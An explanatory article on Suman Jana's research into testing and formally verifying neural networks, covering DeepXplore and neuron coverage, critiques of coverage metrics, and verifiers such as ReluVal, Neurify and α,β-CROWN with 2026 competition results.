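# Suman Jana on the limits of testing and formal verification for machine learning

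## Jana's case for testing and verifying neural networks like software

Suman Jana is an associate professor of computer science at Columbia University who works on computer security and on finding faults in software and neural networks. According to Columbia Engineering's page *Suman Jana*, he finished a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2014, spent a year at Stanford and joined Columbia in 2016. His work on neural networks includes DeepXplore (2017), an early tool for testing them systematically, and the α,β-CROWN family of programs, which prove properties of them.

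Most of this work is based on the proposal that people who build neural networks for critical uses should check them the way software engineers check critical code. How far this can succeed depends on how much engineers can learn about a network from a test measure, how large a network a proving tool can handle, and whether anyone can write down what the network should do.

### Networks, tests and proofs

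A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results (usually with a constant) and passes the sum through a simple activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, defined as max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

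A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights, adjusting them step by step to reduce errors on a large set of examples with known answers. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepXplore* that developers influence the resulting rules only indirectly, through the data and the network's design, and mostly do not know what the rules are.

A single neuron can show how a test differs from a proof. One with a single input x, a weight of 0.5 and a constant of −1 outputs max(0.5x − 1, 0). Suppose the output must never exceed 1 for any x between 0 and 4. This requirement is a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. A test tries one input, such as x = 3, which gives 0.5. That is within the limit, but strictly speaking the tester has learned only about x = 3. A proof covers the whole range. Since 0.5x − 1 grows with x, its largest value is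 1, at x = 4, so the requirement holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the range. If the range is extended to 5, the requirement fails, with x = 5 as a counterexample.

Formal verification does this for real networks, where no one can see the answer by eye. A proof shows only that the network meets its specification, which may be wrong. If the safe limit were actually 0.8, the proof above would still be correct, but the neuron would be unsafe.

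### The argument of the 2019 overview article

Jana makes the case most fully in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, a 2019 overview article with eight co-authors, including Pei and Wang. It starts from the way developers usually evaluate a network, which is to set aside a random part of their data, run the trained network on it and report the share of right answers. Such a test set often contains few corner cases, and sometimes none. These are rare inputs on which a system may fail even though it does well on average.

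If a situation turns up once in a million camera frames, a random test set of 10,000 frames has about a one in a hundred chance of containing it. Even if the set does contain it and the network fails on it, measured accuracy drops by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Yet a car whose camera takes thirty frames a second records a million frames in a little over nine hours.

Collecting more data helps only slowly, because someone has to label each new example with the right answer. In the DeepXplore paper, Pei and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it. High accuracy did not rule out such faults, since other researchers had already shown that changes too small for a person to notice could make the most accurate image classifiers of the time give wrong labels. Jana and co-authors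 considered those attacks too narrow to serve as a test method, because their designers looked for the quickest failure under minimal noise rather than as many failures as possible under realistic changes, such as different lighting.

A defender of ordinary testing could rightly point out that accuracy on a random test set is a fair estimate of how often the system will fail, because what is rare in the test is also rare in use. Jana's argument therefore also needs a claim about how serious the failures can be. The overview article cites three crashes. A Google self-driving car hit a bus partly because its software predicted that the bus would yield, and in 2016 a Tesla on autopilot hit a white trailer that the system had failed to recognise against a bright sky. The article also mentions a similar crash in 2019 but gives no details. The Tesla's driver died in the 2016 crash. Investigators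 also found that the driver had not been paying enough attention, as Archer News Network's *Eye tests for self-driving cars* (2017) recounts.

The crashes are stronger evidence that errors in self-driving systems are dangerous than that the proposed remedy would prevent them. The Tesla crash looks like the kind of lighting problem the group's tools search for. But the Google car wrongly predicted what another driver would do, and it is hard to see how blurring, rotating or dimming test images would have exposed that error.

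Security is a stronger reason to care about rare inputs, because attackers look for them and can produce them on purpose, however seldom they occur naturally. Pei and colleagues found that changing three attributes of a malicious PDF file (its size from 1 to 34, its number of actions from 0 to 21 and its number of font objects from 1 to 20) led a detector to classify it as benign.

Software engineers have long worked on rare faults by measuring how much of a program their tests exercise, generating inputs to reach the rest, and in some cases proving that a certain kind of error cannot happen. Jana and co-authors want the same for neural networks, but they argue that the existing tools do not carry over. In an ordinary program, a developer writes the logic as a series of statements, and the standard measure of thoroughness is statement coverage, the share of those statements that the tests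 run. In a neural network, the logic is in millions of weights, and every input passes through the same multiplications and additions. For most of the networks in the DeepXplore experiments, a single randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

Jana's group built DeepXplore and DeepTest for testing, and VeriVis, ReluVal and Neurify for verification. All of these tools need a specification, but the group writes that a complete specification of correct driving would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. They conjecture that researchers should aim for partial correctness instead, and check a relation between inputs and outputs. Given an input x and a transformation T, such as a slight change in lighting, the network should assign T(x) the same label as x. If the output is a number, such as a steering angle, the two outputs should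 differ by less than a chosen threshold.

This allows checking without having a person label every new image. But the property only requires consistency, so a network that labels a truck as a cloud both before and after someone dims the picture satisfies it.

The five tools make different trade-offs among three factors that Pei and colleagues name: scalability (whether a tool can handle large networks), completeness (whether it can find every violation for a given dataset) and "domain knowledge" (access to the network's internals). Testing tools can handle large image classifiers but may miss errors. ReluVal and Neurify can establish that there are no errors within a given range of inputs, but they need more computation and access to the network's weights. Outsiders can't use them on a commercial vision service because they can only send it images and see the labels it returns.

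VeriVis works this way and appears to do well on all three counts: it needs no access to the internals, checks every case for a given image and transformation, and runs on large systems. But it can handle only transformations that produce a manageable number of distinct images, such as rotations within a few degrees. The range of properties a tool can check is therefore a fourth factor in the trade-off, and arguably the most important one for safety.

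The tools check properties around individual inputs, not over all possible inputs. Jana and co-authors write that the guarantees "should hopefully also generalize", on the usual machine-learning assumption that unseen data come from the same distribution as the dataset. This reliance on the dataset is in tension with their original concern, since corner cases are a worry largely because datasets contain so few of them. A proof about small changes to an ordinary daytime road photograph does not cover a white trailer against a bright sky unless the dataset contains something close to it. Jana and co-authors list this problem first among their open challenges.

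### The 0xdeadbeef analogy

The DeepXplore paper illustrates the intuition behind this approach with an analogy. Suppose a program works properly on every input except 0xdeadbeef, a number written in hexadecimal. If the input is a 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, and a million random tests have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting the fault. But a coverage tool reports that one branch of the program has never run, and the tester can read the condition that guards the branch and supply the value.

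Pei and colleagues give the example of a small neural network that sorts images into cars and faces. One of its neurons responds to noses and another to the colour red. A picture of a clown would strongly activate both. If the network labelled the clown a car, regular testing would almost never reveal the error, because few pictures contain a red nose.

Jana and his co-authors concede that a neural network has no explicit branches, but they argue that a neuron's influence on later neurons shrinks as its output falls and vanishes when the output is zero. This is a fair reply for ReLU networks. The next neuron multiplies the zero by a weight and gets zero, and the ReLU itself switches between two formulas, 0 and x, at a definite point, much as a program does at a branch. The reply is weaker for a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid, whose output gets close to zero without reaching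 it, so the tester has to choose where to draw the line between active and inactive neurons.

Even with ReLUs, the comparison is inexact in ways that matter for testing. The fault in the clown example depends on two neurons being active together. A red car and a pale face, shown separately, would each activate one of them, and a measure that counts neurons one at a time would record both as exercised even though no clown had appeared. Counting combinations instead would be difficult because there are so many. If each neuron can be on or off, thirty neurons allow more than a billion patterns, and the fifteen networks in the DeepXplore experiments had 132,057 neurons in total.

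A tester also can't identify the dangerous condition by inspecting the network. The labels "Nose" and "Red" are illustrative. Foretellix, a company that makes verification software for automated vehicles, notes in its blog post *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017) that a neuron may or may not correspond to a feature that anyone could describe in English. The analogy is a good argument that random tests miss rare behaviour, but a much weaker argument that activating more neurons will find it.

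### Jana's public statements, 2017 to 2026

Jana's best-known remarks date from October 2017, when the group presented DeepXplore at a computer systems conference in Shanghai. Murtha (2017) reports in *Like Self-Driving Cars, Healthcare Must Solve Its Machine Learning Problem* that the group was motivated partly by companies advertising strong results that their networks had achieved only on curated data. When Archer News Network asked whether he would ride in a self-driving car, Jana said "probably not". "Do not trust machine learning yet," he added. "It's like trust, but verify." He was judging the cars and test methods of 2017, and his reason was that the possible combinations of events on the road were too many for any company to cover, even one with Google's resources.

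In the same interview, Jana overstated what testing can do, saying that once developers have tested all the rare situations, they can be confident of a correct decision "even if it comes up one in a million times". The 2019 overview article is more careful and says that the group's testing tools cannot guarantee that they have found all errors, or that there are none, even for a given input and transformation. A strict reading of "trust, but verify" would require proofs, which these tools do not provide.

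Jana's case for testing also extends to software outside the network. In a June 2017 exchange with Foretellix, Jana and his DeepXplore co-authors agreed that any real self-driving car would have a wrapper, other software that handles the network's decisions and catches some of its errors, and that the wrapper "should also be a good testing target". Because of the wrapper, a fault in the network may never affect how the car drives, but a network without faults would not be enough to make the car safe.

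Jana addressed the car industry in AutoSens' *Security and Safety challenges in Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2018), an interview ahead of a conference in Detroit that May. He said the public was uneasy largely because people cannot easily interpret how a neural network reaches its output. Even when it is right most of the time, they find it hard to trust blindly where safety is at stake. Jana wanted companies to be more open about capabilities, limitations and risks, and complained that details of crashes during testing were very hard to get. Those details would also help testers, since each crash may involve a corner case that a test set had missed.

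In the same interview, Jana also called neural networks an efficient and flexible way to learn driving rules that would be tedious and error-prone to write by hand. He named debugging, testing and verification as one of the main remaining technical challenges.

In Columbia Engineering's *Columbia Experts Urge Calm Amid AI Panic* (September 2026), Jana called claims that AI will cause human extinction "highly speculative". He thought it more plausible that AI would make human conflict much worse by intensifying cyberattacks or malicious biological research.

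Jana's research goal has also widened. His home page, *Suman Jana*, as of December 2026, describes it as a science that reasons about programs, neural networks and AI agents "with the same mathematics". This is difficult because programs are discrete, while the mathematics of modern machine learning is continuous. To bridge this gap, his group treats networks as programs to test and verify, and also makes programs smooth enough for the gradient methods of machine learning to work on them. It has used the second approach in fuzzing, which feeds a program masses of generated inputs to make it fail.

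For AI agents this is still an aim. The results Jana singles out on the page concern programs and neural networks. The description of his spring 2026 course on the security of machine learning and language models, Columbia University's *COMS 4995* (2026), lists protections including secure prompt design, policy enforcement and layered defences, but does not mention formal verification.

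## What neuron coverage measures and what it assures

Almost any input runs all of a neural network's code, so code coverage can't show how thorough the network's tests are. In DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage as a replacement, which they compute from the numbers that pass through the network.

### Counting active neurons

A neuron counts as covered once its output has exceeded a chosen threshold for at least one test input. For a test set T, a network with the set of neurons N, and a threshold t,

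NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". (The printed formula has "for all x", evidently a slip, since the authors write elsewhere that one input is enough.) In the paper's example, a picture of a red car raises the outputs of five of a small network's eight neurons above zero, so coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. If a second picture activates one of the other three, coverage rises to 0.75. Adding pictures never lowers coverage, and their order doesn't matter.

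Pei and colleagues found that at a threshold of 0.75, ten randomly picked inputs covered 0.3% to 1.5% of the neurons in three large photo classifiers and 2.5% to 3.9% in three driving networks. These figures depend heavily on the threshold, which makes them a weaker argument for more testing than they appear. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the coverage of unmodified test images on eight networks, after scaling each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1. Average coverage was 85.6% at a threshold of 0, 22.8% at 0.2, 4.8% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.75. A tester could therefore describe the same images as covering most of a network or almost none of it. Statement coverage doesn't depend on a threshold, because a line of code either ran or did not.

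Still, a test set that activates many different neurons is likely to contain different kinds of input. Pei and colleagues found that an image activated about 84 neurons on average in a 268-neuron network that reads handwritten digits. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared only about 46. This doesn't establish that such a test set is also more likely to expose errors.

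### How DeepXplore searches for errors

Even with perfect coverage, a tester still needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether an output is right. The usual oracle for images is a person who labels them. DeepXplore instead uses differential testing, which runs several networks built for the same task on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of error.

The search starts from a seed, an unlabelled input on which all the networks agree. Suppose they all label a photograph "car". DeepXplore picks one network at random and looks for a change to the photograph that makes this network drop the label while the others keep it. At the same time it tries to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. It combines these aims in one quantity, which it tries to make as large as possible:

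Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to the original label c for input x, j is the network picked at random, and fₙ(x) is the output of the inactive neuron. The sum is large when the other networks still give "car" a high probability, and the subtracted term is small when network j gives it a low one. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each aim.

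To increase this quantity, DeepXplore computes its gradient, which shows how a slight change in each pixel's brightness would affect it. It then moves the image a small step in the direction of the gradient and repeats the process. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights, whereas DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Once the networks disagree, the program saves the image, records which neurons it activated and goes on to the next seed. It stops when coverage reaches the user's target.

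Without constraints, this procedure could produce images that no camera would take, so DeepXplore alters the gradient before each step to respect constraints. One allows only changes in lighting, making every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount. Another allows changes only inside a small rectangle, to imitate a partly blocked lens, and a third adds tiny black patches to imitate dirt. For Android malware, DeepXplore may add entries to the app's manifest (the file that declares its permissions and components) but may not remove any, so that the app keeps working.

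Pei and colleagues tested three networks for each of five tasks: reading digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, and detecting malicious PDF files and Android apps. For each network, they started from 2,000 seeds and found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that made the networks for that task disagree. Finding one took less than a second on average on a laptop. One driving network correctly turned left on a bend, but when the same image was slightly darker, it turned right, into the guardrail. DeepXplore's inputs also covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial inputs, which an attack algorithm has altered slightly to fool a network.

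The generated inputs can also help repair a network. The group added 100 of them to the 60,000 training images of three small digit-recognition networks and trained the networks for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than it did with 100 random or adversarial images. The group gave each new image the label that most of the networks predicted, so nobody had to label the images by hand. In another experiment, the group relabelled 30% of the 9s in a training set as 1s and compared a network trained on this set with one trained on the correct labels. Using inputs on which the two networks disagreed, the group found 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

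### What agreement between networks can hide

Majority voting works only if the majority is right, and differential testing can't detect an error that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues considered this a minor problem, since developers mostly build and train their networks independently. But the three driving networks in their own experiments were variants of a single Nvidia design, and the group trained all three on the same footage, so none of them could learn a situation missing from it.

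In its 2017 exchange with the group, Foretellix argued that a developer might forget to train a network on driving on the left, or on people painted on the side of a bus, and still reach 100% neuron coverage "on a very buggy system". The group completely agreed that full coverage gives no guarantee about all possible bugs, and accepted that missing a shared error is a limitation of differential testing. Foretellix then pointed out that adversarial images made for one network often fool others. The group answered that many of the errors in its experiments had not carried over to other networks, and that differential testing is meant to find errors of that kind. This is a fair account of the method, but it means that differential testing is least likely to find the errors that are most common across the industry.

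Two driving networks can also disagree and both be right, for example when a car could safely pass an obstacle on either side. This can hardly happen with digits as long as the image is still legible, because two different labels can't both be correct. The thousands of disagreements found for driving are therefore better understood as possible errors that someone still has to check.

DeepTest, the group's tool for self-driving cars, checks steering angles for consistency instead of using a second network. It reports an error if transforming a road image changes the angle by more than a set tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because there is rarely a single correct steering angle. The tool reports harmless variation if the tolerance is too small and misses real errors if it is too large.

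In the 2019 version of the DeepXplore paper, Pei and colleagues describe further limits. The tool tries only a few kinds of change, and realistic shadows cast by other objects remained an open problem. Rain and snow are difficult because there is no direct way to compute a gradient for them. The tool also searches only near its seed inputs.

Jana's more confident remark to Archer News Network about testing all the rare situations depends on a condition that no coverage score can establish. Full coverage is easy to reach. For the driving networks, DeepXplore needed 12 seed images and about 12 seconds to activate every neuron outside the fully connected layers, which the group left out because some of their neurons are very hard to activate. Those 12 scenes and their variations don't represent everything that can happen on a road. The PDF detectors are an even clearer case, because their ordinary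 test set already covered 100% of the neurons and DeepXplore still found between 789 and 1,253 disagreements for each detector.

### Whether higher coverage means better tests

DeepXplore's success in finding errors does not establish the value of its coverage score. Confirming an error takes little theory, since anyone can run the darker road image and see where the car goes. To support the coverage score, someone has to show that test sets with higher coverage are better at exposing faults.

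One experiment in the original paper isolates the effect of coverage. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on digits three times with the coverage term switched off (λ₂ = 0) and three times with it on (λ₂ = 1). Switching it on raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14%, for example from 871 to 776. They argue that a raw count is a poor measure because a tool can inflate it by finding the same fault repeatedly. They prefer diversity, measured as the total pixel difference between each new image and its seed, and this rose by 7 to 30%.

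The objection to raw counts is sound, but pixel difference is a weak alternative. In this experiment DeepXplore could only make whole images lighter or darker, so a larger difference mostly means a stronger change in brightness and doesn't show that the tool found more kinds of fault.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that the errors coverage-based tools find probably come from searching for adversarial inputs, not from high coverage. Coverage criteria divide a network's possible internal states into many small regions. In what they call a preliminary exploration, adversarial examples turned up throughout these regions, while natural inputs were very sparse. This fits DeepXplore's own figures, in which the search found more disagreements when it ignored coverage.

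Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. They modified two standard attack algorithms by adding a term that spreads activity more evenly over a network's neurons, which tends to raise coverage. They used the modified algorithms to generate 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, then checked whether the sets with higher coverage were better on three measures. Of 64 correlations between coverage and success in causing errors, only 2 were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. For how natural the images looked, only 1 of 64 was strong and positive, and 44 were negative. For how evenly the networks' answers were spread over the possible labels, 3 were strong and positive, and 21 were negative.

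The answers are uneven because some kinds of input activate more neurons than others, so an algorithm can raise coverage by making every input look like those kinds. In one test that began with equal numbers of each digit, 45% of the network's answers became "8". The study also found that the original tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest, had turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering label. This weakens the first claim too, since a wrong angle on a blank image is little evidence of how a car would drive.

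The study is better evidence against using coverage as a goal than against measuring it. The attack's average success rate fell from 65% without the coverage term to 53% at the term's lowest weight and 35% at its highest. Part of the negative result may therefore come from giving an algorithm a second goal. A varied test set collected on the road might have high coverage without this problem. The study also counted only successful attacks as errors, a kind that Jana and co-authors considered too narrow. Harel-Canada and colleagues write that they do not consider neuron coverage useless and that they are warning against its use as the objective. They add that code coverage may not predict how many defects tests find in ordinary software either, so neuron coverage may have inherited this weakness when Jana's group adapted the idea.

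### Refined measures and language models

One defence of coverage is that the first version was too crude. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed DeepGauge, a set of finer criteria. One of them divides the range of each neuron's output into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach, so that a neuron no longer counts as fully covered after a single strong response. Another checks for outputs outside the expected range. When Ma and colleagues added adversarial images to ordinary test sets, most of the scores went up. The criteria are therefore sensitive to adversarial images, but a tester who raises the scores by other means will not necessarily find more errors.

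Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accepted that the existing criteria had shown little correlation with the quality of tests, and replaced neuron counts with a measure called Neural Coverage. It is based on how widely the outputs of the neurons in a layer vary and how far they vary together. It averages the absolute values of these variances and covariances within each layer, then adds up the layers. This includes relations between neurons, which a simple count leaves out.

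But Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that the result is no longer a coverage measure. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the first two tests are still there. Yuan and colleagues deal with this by ignoring any input that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the +5 and −5 tests run first and 100 if they run last.

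Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images twenty times for each of six combinations of network and dataset, and the gap between the highest and lowest Neural Coverage scores reached 10.42%. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total. Neural Coverage also has no upper limit, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing. The original neuron coverage has none of these faults because it uses a threshold to count each neuron as either covered or not, but this discards most of the information about how the network responded.

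Kim and colleagues also question how researchers on both sides have judged these measures. A test set made up entirely of rare cases might find many faults and still cover little, so they do not think coverage should be equated with the power to reveal faults. This partly answers the study by Harel-Canada and colleagues, but evidence that high coverage makes a network safer to use is still missing. Kim and colleagues recommend testing the measures on real faults or deliberately planted ones, and note that there is not yet a comprehensive collection of real faults. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers and still listed the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

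Most of this research concerned image networks. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended it to language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMa, which are much smaller than the leading models of 2026. As a control, they also compared inputs that cause errors with inputs that contain random noise. The inputs that cause errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the noisy ones. Most of the increase that earlier researchers saw with adversarial examples may therefore have come from the inputs being new, whether or not the model got them wrong.

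The measures were better indicators of variety. They tracked the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the spread over categories in 30 of 33, in line with what Pei and colleagues had seen with digits in 2017. A tester could reasonably use them to notice that a test set is too uniform. Using them to guide test generation helped only slightly, producing 3.35% or 4.56% more adversarial samples (the paper gives both figures). Ren and colleagues doubt that this gain justifies the extra computation on models with so many neurons.

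## Complete verification and how far it scales

Formal verification can rule out errors that tests would miss, but only if the verifier is sound, which means that it reports that a property holds only when it does. A complete verifier, given enough time, also settles every case with a proof or a counterexample, whereas an incomplete one may give up on a property that is true. (In their 2019 overview article, Pei and colleagues use "completeness" differently, for finding all violations on a given dataset.)

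### Why complete verification is hard

A ReLU is linear on either side of zero. If we fix which of a network's ReLUs are on and which are off, the whole network becomes a linear function, and standard solvers can find its largest value exactly. But every ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of combinations, so 300 of them produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark in which Edoardo Manino translates a logical formula into a small ReLU network. The network can output 1 or more on a permitted input only if some choice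 of true and false values satisfies the formula. Proving that the output stays below 1 therefore proves that nothing satisfies the formula, and deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is a classic NP-complete problem.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. When the input range is small, the inputs to most ReLUs usually stay on one side of zero, so a verifier has to consider both the positive and negative cases only for the rest.

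### A worked example

Take f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x for x between −1 and 1, and the property that f(x) never exceeds 0.25. The first two terms always add up to x, so f is zero everywhere and the property is true. A verifier has to work this out from the separate parts.

Interval arithmetic replaces each term with its range. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, −ReLU(−x) between −1 and 0, and −x between −1 and 1. Adding the upper bounds gives f ≤ 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. This bound is correct but far too loose, because the first term reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the last only at x = −1.

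Linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. Using the upper line for ReLU(x) and the lower line for ReLU(−x) gives

f(x) ≤ (x/2 + 1/2) − (−x/2) − x = 1/2

The bound is much better because the terms containing x now cancel, but 0.5 is still above 0.25.

Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem. For x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so f = x − 0 − x = 0. For x ≤ 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is −x, so f = 0 + x − x = 0. This proves the property on both halves. If the bound on one half had still been too loose, the verifier would have split that half again.

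### ReluVal and Neurify

Reluplex, the tool that Jana's group set out to beat, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent temporarily, then repairs them, splitting into cases only if necessary. Its main test was ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Each network was about ten times larger than the networks earlier verifiers could handle.

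In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), Wang, Pei and colleagues replaced the solver with interval arithmetic. Their tool, ReluVal, improves on plain intervals by carrying a formula in terms of the inputs through every ReLU that is certainly on. If a ReLU could be on or off, the tool uses plain numbers instead. In the example above, both ReLUs are uncertain, so ReluVal's first bound is still 2. It then halves the input range, and on each half the formulas cancel to give 0. Plain interval arithmetic would need eight pieces, each 0.25 wide, to prove the same property.

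ReluVal settled all fifteen ACAS Xu properties that the group tried and was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. The speed-up ranged from almost nothing on one property to a factor of 24,580 on another. ReluVal took about four hours to settle a property that Reluplex had failed to settle in more than five days. It also found a violation in each of 40 cases that contained one, while a leading attack algorithm starting from 50 random inputs found violations in only 24 of them.

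Halving input ranges works well with five inputs but much less well with hundreds. On a digit-recognition network with 784 inputs and two layers of 512 neurons, ReluVal proved that 956 of 1,000 images kept their label when no pixel changed by more than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. For changes of up to 2, it proved this for only 721. For larger changes, the number fell quickly towards zero as more cases timed out.

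Wang, Pei and colleagues' next tool, Neurify, uses linear relaxation for the uncertain ReLUs (*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, 2018). It also splits on a neuron instead of an input, treating the neuron as on in one case and off in the other. It starts with the uncertain neurons that affect the output most and passes each case to a linear solver. The relaxation allows combinations of values that the real network can't produce, so Neurify checks any apparent counterexample by running the network on it.

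The group tested Neurify on nine networks with a limit of one hour per property. It left 701 of 4,198 properties undecided, about one in six. It settled every ACAS Xu property. It timed out on 35% of the properties for the largest malware detector and 26% for a steering network with 10,276 ReLUs, the largest network in the study.

The steering results are also limited. Wang and colleagues counted any change in steering direction of less than 30 degrees as safe, which is a generous limit for a car. Even so, when every pixel could change by 1, Neurify proved the property for only five of ten images and left the other five undecided. When every pixel could change by 2, it proved the property for one image and found violations for two.

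The 2019 overview article reports that Neurify is over 20 times faster than ReluVal and 5,000 times faster than Reluplex. The Neurify paper gives the 5,000 figure as an average in its introduction but as a maximum in its results, and the speed-ups in its table range from 8 to 148,872. The total times for the fifteen ACAS Xu properties are more informative. Neurify took about 5 hours, ReluVal 49 and Reluplex at least 420, which makes Neurify about 9 times faster than ReluVal and at least 78 times faster than Reluplex. These gains are smaller than the reported ones because one hard property took up most of Neurify's time, and its advantage on that property was slight.

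The overview article also says ReluVal scales to networks with tens of thousands of neurons, but the largest network in the ReluVal paper had 1,024 hidden neurons.

### Beta-CROWN and GCP-CROWN

Calling a linear solver for every case takes a lot of computation when there are many cases. Bound propagation takes less. It passes straight-line bounds through the network layer by layer, using calculations that graphics processors (GPUs) can do very quickly. CROWN, an existing bound propagation method, was fast but couldn't make full use of the information from splitting a neuron.

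*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which Jana co-wrote, solved this problem with adjustable numbers called β. Suppose a verifier is working on the case x ≥ 0 and has reached the bound f ≤ −x. If it still uses the full range of x, from −1 to 1, it gets an upper limit of 1. But x is never negative in this case, so adding βx, with any β of zero or more, can't make the bound false. With β = 1, the bound becomes −x + x = 0. If there were only one input, it would be simpler to shorten its range. But for a neuron deep inside a network, the condition involves many inputs at once, and the β term lets the verifier use it without a linear solver.

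Beta-CROWN was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear solvers, and fewer cases timed out. A user can also stop it early and still have a valid bound, though the bound may be too loose to determine whether the property holds.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, again including Jana, introduced GCP-CROWN in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), which added cutting planes. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that the real network always satisfies but the relaxation doesn't. In the worked example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) ≤ x holds for every x, and adding it proves the property without any splitting. Useful constraints are harder to find in a real network, and GCP-CROWN gets them from a general-purpose optimisation program. The paper lists relying on that program as a limitation, since a method designed for neural networks might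 find stronger constraints faster. It also notes that the approach was built for ReLU networks and may be difficult to extend to curved activation functions.

### Results from the 2026 competition

The α,β-CROWN verifier combines these methods. Jana lists it as the winner of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It won both tracks again in 2026, with a team from the University of Illinois.

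The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The participants vote on the benchmarks and can tune their tools to them, so α,β-CROWN might not settle as large a share of the questions an engineer might ask about a new network.

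The runner-up was Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 cases and received no penalties.

The table gives some of α,β-CROWN's results from the report by Ladner and colleagues.

| Networks | Parameters | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
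| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Some ACAS Xu properties once took days to settle, but three tools now settle all of them with a limit of about two minutes each. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably keeps most of its ReLUs on one side of zero. Although the vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on more than a third of their cases. For the traffic sign classifiers, all 36 answers were counterexamples, and no tool in the competition proved any property.

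ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. The result is hard to assess because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose false proofs. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but it lowers accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers trained this way, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. About 5% timed out overall, and 14% did for one network. That network classified 85% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 60% as both correct and safe from changes of up to 2 brightness levels per pixel. Two networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels had an ordinary accuracy of only about 57% and a certified accuracy of about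 35%.

### Batch normalization and sigmoid

In 2019, Pei and colleagues acknowledged that their tools couldn't handle batch normalization, which rescales the values in a layer, or activation functions such as the sigmoid. Verifiers now support both. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers in the table use batch normalization. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 cases on a benchmark whose networks contain sigmoids, and 68 of 69 on a power-grid benchmark that combines sigmoids with sines and cosines.

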